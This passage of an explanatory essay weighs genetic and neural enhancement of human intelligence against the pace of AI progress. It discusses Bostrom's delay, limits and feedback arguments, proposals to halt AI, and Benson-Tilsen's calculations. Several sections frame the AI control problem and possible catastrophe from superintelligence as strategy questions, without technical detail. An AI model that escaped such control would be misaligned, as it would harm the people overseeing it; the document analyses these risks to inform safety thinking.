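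The point about form is harder to dismiss. A diagram can make obvious a relationship that takes a page of text to explain, and some patterns of direct stimulation might be clearer still. Bostrom in effect asked why the same information should not go to the retina as a picture, or to the ear as sound. If the brain is flexible enough to learn a strange new input through electrodes, it can probably learn it through the senses too. To refute this, someone would have to find information that the brain can absorb only through an implant, and nobody has yet done so.

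Musk himself gave a reason to doubt that bandwidth is the right target. Before someone speaks, much of the brain's work is compressing a complex idea into a few words, and he conceded that this may help by forcing people to find what is essential. He expected people with a faster channel to become "far more verbose", though he would still prefer one, as he prefers a computer with more memory. However, if compression is part of thinking, a device that bypassed it could make people communicate more without reasoning better.

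Sandberg recalled "a bit of face-palming" at the institute when Musk first proposed implants as a way to keep up with AI, because the biological half of the partnership would still be the slow half. In 2014, a reading group commenter who had done doctoral research on brain-computer interfaces agreed with everything Bostrom wrote about them. This is one person's opinion, but the trials since then have not contradicted it.

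### Sending thoughts from one brain to another

Bostrom argued that brains have no common format for storing information, so implants could not simply bypass language and copy an expert's understanding of chemistry into a student's brain, as some people hope. Each brain develops its own way of representing a concept, depending on its experiences, and probably spreads the meaning across large overlapping groups of neurons. No simple map from one brain's neurons to another's would transfer a thought. People need shared symbols for that, which language already provides.

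An anonymous commenter in the reading group was less pessimistic, noting that software had already reconstructed rough images from activity in the visual cortex. An interface might be tuned to each person over a learning period. The LessWrong post *telepathy is algorithmically easy* describes a version in which nobody has to decode the brain's format beforehand. Two people with implants that read and write enough neural activity would exchange signals while talking normally, using speech as "training wheels" until they had learned a private code. If the sender thought of one molecule and the receiver recognised a similar one, they could correct the mistake aloud and try again.

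This is a good answer to the claim that different formats make the transfer impossible. Children learn a first language in a similar way, without knowing how their parents' brains store words. But it assumes hardware that can read and write far more neural activity than any present implant, and most of the 2026 speech devices only read. It is also unclear how much faster than speech the private code would be, since the receiver would still have to make sense of it. If the two brains can't learn the code by themselves, the interface would have to translate between them. Bostrom thought building such a translator would probably require human-level AI, in which case the implant could not arrive in time to help people keep up with AI before it reached that level.

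## Why Bostrom expected machines to get ahead, and whether enhancement is still worth pursuing

If no pill or implant can make adults much more intelligent, large gains have to wait for genetically selected children to grow up. That delay is one reason Bostrom expected machines to get ahead. He also argued that computers have far higher limits than brains, and that more intelligent people would build AI sooner.

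### Delay

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated how long genetic enhancement would take to affect society. He allowed 5–10 years for researchers to gather enough genetic data, ten for large numbers of parents to start using selection, and 20–25 for the children conceived this way to grow up and begin productive work. The total is 35–45 years, so enhanced people would begin to have a significant effect on society between 2049 and 2059, counting from 2014. A few children of the earliest users would start work about a decade sooner.

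New reproductive methods usually need at least another decade of safety studies between the laboratory and the clinic. Simple embryo selection largely avoids this delay because it uses standard IVF and chooses among embryos that the clinic might have implanted anyway. Iterated embryo selection would still need those studies. A laboratory could complete ten generations of selection in five years, at six months each, but the child born from the final embryo would still need time to reach adulthood.

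The hardest part to predict was how many people would use embryo selection. In a 2004 poll, only 28% of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence. But opinion on reproduction can change quickly. The share of Americans who said they would use IVF to treat infertility rose from 18% a few years before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 to 53% shortly afterwards. Bostrom thought attitudes to embryo selection might change within a decade once it clearly worked.

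Researchers now have scores good enough for modest selection, a little later than Bostrom allowed for, but few parents use them. If the ten years of uptake began in 2026, the same calculation would give 2056–2061.

### Limits

Bostrom's second argument compares what brains and computers could ultimately do. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The brain makes up for much of this by running billions of neurons at once, but that doesn't help with tasks that require many steps in sequence. Bostrom estimated that the brain can perform at most about a hundred such steps a second.

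Slow signals also limit a brain's size. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, so a brain can't be much more than 60 centimetres across if a signal is to cross it and return within ten milliseconds. A computer that used light could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet that time limit.

Programmers can also change a program and test the result immediately, and they can make as many copies as they have hardware to run. In an earlier essay, Bostrom pointed out that each copy could start with all the knowledge of its predecessors, whereas every human child, however gifted, has to learn from the beginning.

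The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio doubted that more computing power and knowledge would necessarily produce much higher intelligence. Brundage (2015) reports in *Taking superintelligence seriously* that Bengio thought AI might meet a "wall" of rapidly growing complexity that also limits human minds. Such a wall could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their larger brains. If it exists, computers might only become as intelligent as people. They would still have an advantage, though a smaller one, because they would be faster and easier to copy.

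Adding more minds might also achieve less than expected. In *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter, one commenter calculated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science recognises and spreads discoveries. Others thought earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and a graphene researcher said each new experiment in that field had been much harder than the last. Either explanation lowers the value of a million enhanced scientists as well as that of a million copied AI researchers, so neither helps biology keep up.

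### Feedback

Bostrom's third argument, which he made in his essay for The Conversation, is that enhancement would "hasten the day when machines overtake us", because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science.

A participant in *SRG 4* took a well-known argument for an intelligence explosion and replaced the machines with people. In this version, an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who could do the same. The reasoning works about as well as the original, but each cycle of this human feedback loop takes a generation, while developers can train a new AI model in months.

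It is unclear how strongly either loop would accelerate progress. Brundage reports that Katja Grace, the researcher who ran the reading group, found surprisingly little evidence that technologies with more funding advance faster. Her finding is only indirect evidence on this question, because money mostly buys more researchers, while enhancement would supply better ones.

If AI reached human level only in 2100, the delay argument would fail, because enhanced people would already have been at work for decades. The feedback argument would be at its strongest, because many of them would be working on AI. If a safe gene therapy could instead make adults brilliant within a year, the delay would disappear and the feedback would begin at once. The limits argument holds in both cases, but it doesn't establish when machines would get ahead, and it matters only if somebody eventually builds them.

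### Why Bostrom favoured enhancement anyway

Bostrom still saw value in enhancement. He wrote that enhancing people first was perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence. He thought it would be better on balance for more competent people to oversee the transition, even if they brought it about somewhat earlier.

Bostrom's reasoning depends on what he called the control problem, which is how to ensure that superintelligent machines are safe and beneficial. If enhancement sped up all research equally, people would have fewer years to prepare, but they would do the same amount of safety work in that time and be more capable when the machines arrived. The lost years would matter more if preparation depended mainly on experience, as learning to avoid war might. Bostrom thought the control problem depended more on foresight and theory, because nobody could practise on a superintelligence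 beforehand.

He also expected enhancement to help safety research more than AI development. Building AI involves a lot of trial and error, where time can make up for a lack of brilliance, but he thought the control problem allowed much less trial and error. More intelligent societies would also be more likely to see the need for safety work. The trial-and-error argument is weaker now because much safety research consists of experiments on existing models.

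The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian AI safety organisation where Shulman had been a research fellow, was less sure. In 2013, MIRI's *New Paper* singled out iterated embryo selection as possibly the only biological method that could substantially change the odds of safe AI, but MIRI could not tell whether it would raise or lower them. A wiser humanity might be more likely to get AI right. But a larger supply of talented researchers might speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, because safety work may be harder to divide among many people.

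Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of enhancement. A few people of extraordinary ability would help most with problems that are hard to divide among many people, while a modest rise in ability across a large population would mainly produce more good engineers.

At today's scale, selection would do little of either. The lowest level of uptake that Shulman and Bostrom considered was 0.25% of American parents, which would mean about 9,000 selected children a year. If selection raised their IQs by an average of 5 points, about 30 of them would score above 145 instead of about 12. Nearly 5,000 children who would score that high are born in the country every year anyway. Shulman and Bostrom likewise expected the direct effect at this level to be negligible for a generation. They expected the scores typical of eminent scientists to become at least ten times as common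 only with near-universal use, stem cell-derived eggs and a choice among a hundred embryos.

### The forecast compared with 2026

Bostrom said in 2014 that he had no strong opinion about when human-level AI would arrive. He cited a survey in which leading researchers gave even odds that by 2050 a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, but he thought this could happen much sooner or much later. He had been bolder in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997), which outlined a case for superhuman AI by about 2033.

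Recent progress makes the earlier date look more plausible than 2050. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, partly tests the survey's definition. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent initially did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The index covers only remote work, so it leaves out jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

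AI development is also speeding up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Bostrom expected enhanced people to speed up AI research, but AI has begun to do so before any enhanced people have grown up.

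Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, provisionally puts the odds of a basic version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). AGI means AI with broadly human abilities. Legg's estimate is one insider's forecast and much weaker evidence than the measurements.

A child whose parents selected the embryo early in 2026 will turn 20 in 2046 and, after a doctorate, might begin independent research in about 2053. If Legg is right, basic AGI will arrive before the child is two. The survey's midpoint for human-level AI is later, when the child will be about 24 and still a student. Even then, the child would have had almost no time to contribute first, and a gain of 4 to 7 IQ points would not have made the child exceptional.

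Much larger gains would take longer. Hayashi estimates that viable human eggs or sperm will be grown in the laboratory in the early 2030s. If safety studies then took a decade and the children took twenty years to grow up, the first adults produced by iterated selection would appear in the early 2060s.

### Halting AI while people catch up

Some people who accept such dates conclude that the world should stop AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs in a March 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*. He proposed that governments limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the limit as algorithms became more efficient. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares again call for an immediate halt in a book Penguin published in September 2025.

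Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has argued in most detail that enhancement should follow a halt to AI development. Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) introduces Benson-Tilsen as a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic enhancement, after seven years at MIRI. *New cause area* gives the reason for going beyond a halt: "in the long run, you still need an out!" In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for "human intelligence amplification", Benson-Tilsen writes that Yudkowsky sees enhancement as a main way out, chiefly because very intelligent people might solve the control problem during the delay.

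*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal well beyond today's embryo selection: many people seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. This would be a gain of 105 IQ points, which would take more than eight rounds of iterated selection even at Shulman and Bostrom's upper bound of 13 points a round. Nobody knows whether genetic effects still add up that far above the average. The proposed methods combine stem cell-derived gametes with repeated selection, the selection of individual chromosomes, or repeated gene editing.

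Many of the resulting people might choose to build AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts this objection and lists others in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. One reply is that more intelligent AI researchers would find the danger harder to ignore. Another uses Bostrom's "reversal test": hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. But a less intelligent humanity might take centuries longer to build AI, and supporters of a halt want delay, so the test is less persuasive here than it would be for, say, curing disease.

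Bostrom distinguished intelligence from wisdom. He described a society that could solve almost any technical problem and still destroy itself by neglecting a few large risks. In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen responds to this problem by proposing to enhance many people, in the hope that some will also happen to be wise.

Other critics object to the means. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding that they want superintelligence built once it is safe. Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* argues that Bostrom rejects state coercion but hopes social pressure will achieve eugenic ends without it. In the book, however, Bostrom presents that pressure as a possibility. He also warns that some governments might select for obedience or cowardice in everyone outside the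 ruling clan. The critics are right that parents' choices might not stay free for long, since Bostrom expected that countries that refused to take part would fear falling behind.

The most damaging objection to enhancement is still that it would take too long. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* wrote that it would clearly be much slower than superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ* that genetic methods are almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but thinks confidence in such an early date is unjustified. In Benson-Tilsen's view, today's AI mostly reproduces skills found in human data and is still poor at generating good new concepts.

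That was easier to defend before the mathematical results of 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects it to take decades too. Geneticists can learn from natural variation among billions of people, but nobody has comparable data on how to improve an adult brain. Each experiment might take months or years, and the adult brain has already lost much of its flexibility. Bostrom had similar doubts about gene therapy for adults.

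Benson-Tilsen also argues that slow enhancement is worth accelerating even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose enhancement would eventually protect humanity from AGI, and extra effort could bring that protection forward from year 50 to year 40. The benefit is the probability that AGI would have arrived between those years. *FAQ* calculates this for a 5% and a 10% yearly chance of AGI, and the other two rows use the same formula.

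| Chance of AGI each year | No AGI by year 40 | No AGI by year 50 | Reduction in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.012 |

These figures overstate the benefit of enhancement, because they assume that AGI would certainly cause a catastrophe and that enhancement would certainly prevent it. The estimated benefit also falls steeply if AGI is likely to arrive sooner. Doubling the yearly chance of AGI arriving from 10% to 20% cuts the benefit about eightyfold.

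Part of the argument still holds if the yearly chance is uncertain. Someone who thinks it is probably 20%, but allows one chance in ten that it is only 2%, should still expect a reduction of about 0.8 percentage points, almost all of it from the slower 2% scenario. An effective halt would create a slow scenario, but it would have to last until at least the 2060s for iterated selection to produce its first adults, and longer for them to solve the control problem.
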